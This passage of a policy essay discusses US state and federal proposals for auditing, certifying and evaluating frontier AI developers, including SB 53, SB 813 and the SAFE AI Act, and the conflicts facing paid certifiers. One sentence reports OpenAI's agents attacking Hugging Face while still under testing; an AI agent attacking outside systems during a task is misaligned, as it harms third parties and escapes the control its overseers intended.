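California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents to the state and disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but it does not require an audit. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required annual audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, also focuses on published safety plans and incident reports.

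Another approach is to reward companies for submitting to checks. SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in California in 2025, would have had the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification would have helped a developer defend itself against claims for injury or property damage. The bill stalled in the state senate that year. Fathom, a non-profit that supported the bill, has promoted similar "independent verification organizations" in other states.

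The legal effect of certification matters to someone like the neighbour whose flat was ruined when a heating agent let a pipe freeze. If certification were a complete defence, she would lose to a certified developer even if she could prove the developer had been careless. If it only created a presumption of reasonable care, she could still win, but she would need evidence to rebut that presumption.

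Supporters argue that this would give developers a reason to accept outside checks without waiting for legislators to agree on detailed rules. That is a real advantage, and the state could withdraw approval from a lax certifier. But developers would choose their certifier and would prefer a lenient one. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate mortgage securities the banks had issued. A certificate based on a company's procedures would also be a poor reason to reject the neighbour's claim, because it would not show whether anyone had tested the agent in a cold week. It would make more sense for the certificate to count only for risks that the certifier had tested, in the version of the agent that caused the damage.

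### Evaluators with legal powers

The leading AI companies have pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent auditors or evaluators (Anthropic). Congress is considering whether to require some form of outside evaluation. According to Hashim and colleagues, three proposals would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None had become law by early December 2026.

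Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so evaluators would have more freedom but less to measure a model against. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, so an evaluation could stop a release. But a check before release can come too late, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them.

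The SAFE AI Act comes closest to Amodei's comparison with banking, because it would place government evaluators inside the companies. A company could not dismiss them for an unwelcome finding, and their access would not depend on its goodwill. They would still need enough skilled people. At Anthropic, METR needed two and a half people for eleven weeks to answer essentially one question. Anthropic has favoured a lighter system in Congress. The Next Web reported in October that the company had circulated a draft bill under which evaluators would not need a licence.

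Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. If Anthropic kept up the pace that METR estimated, then before the first government evaluator arrived it would make as much progress as it would have made in about three years at its earlier rate. Across the range METR thought plausible, the equivalent is two to four and a half years.
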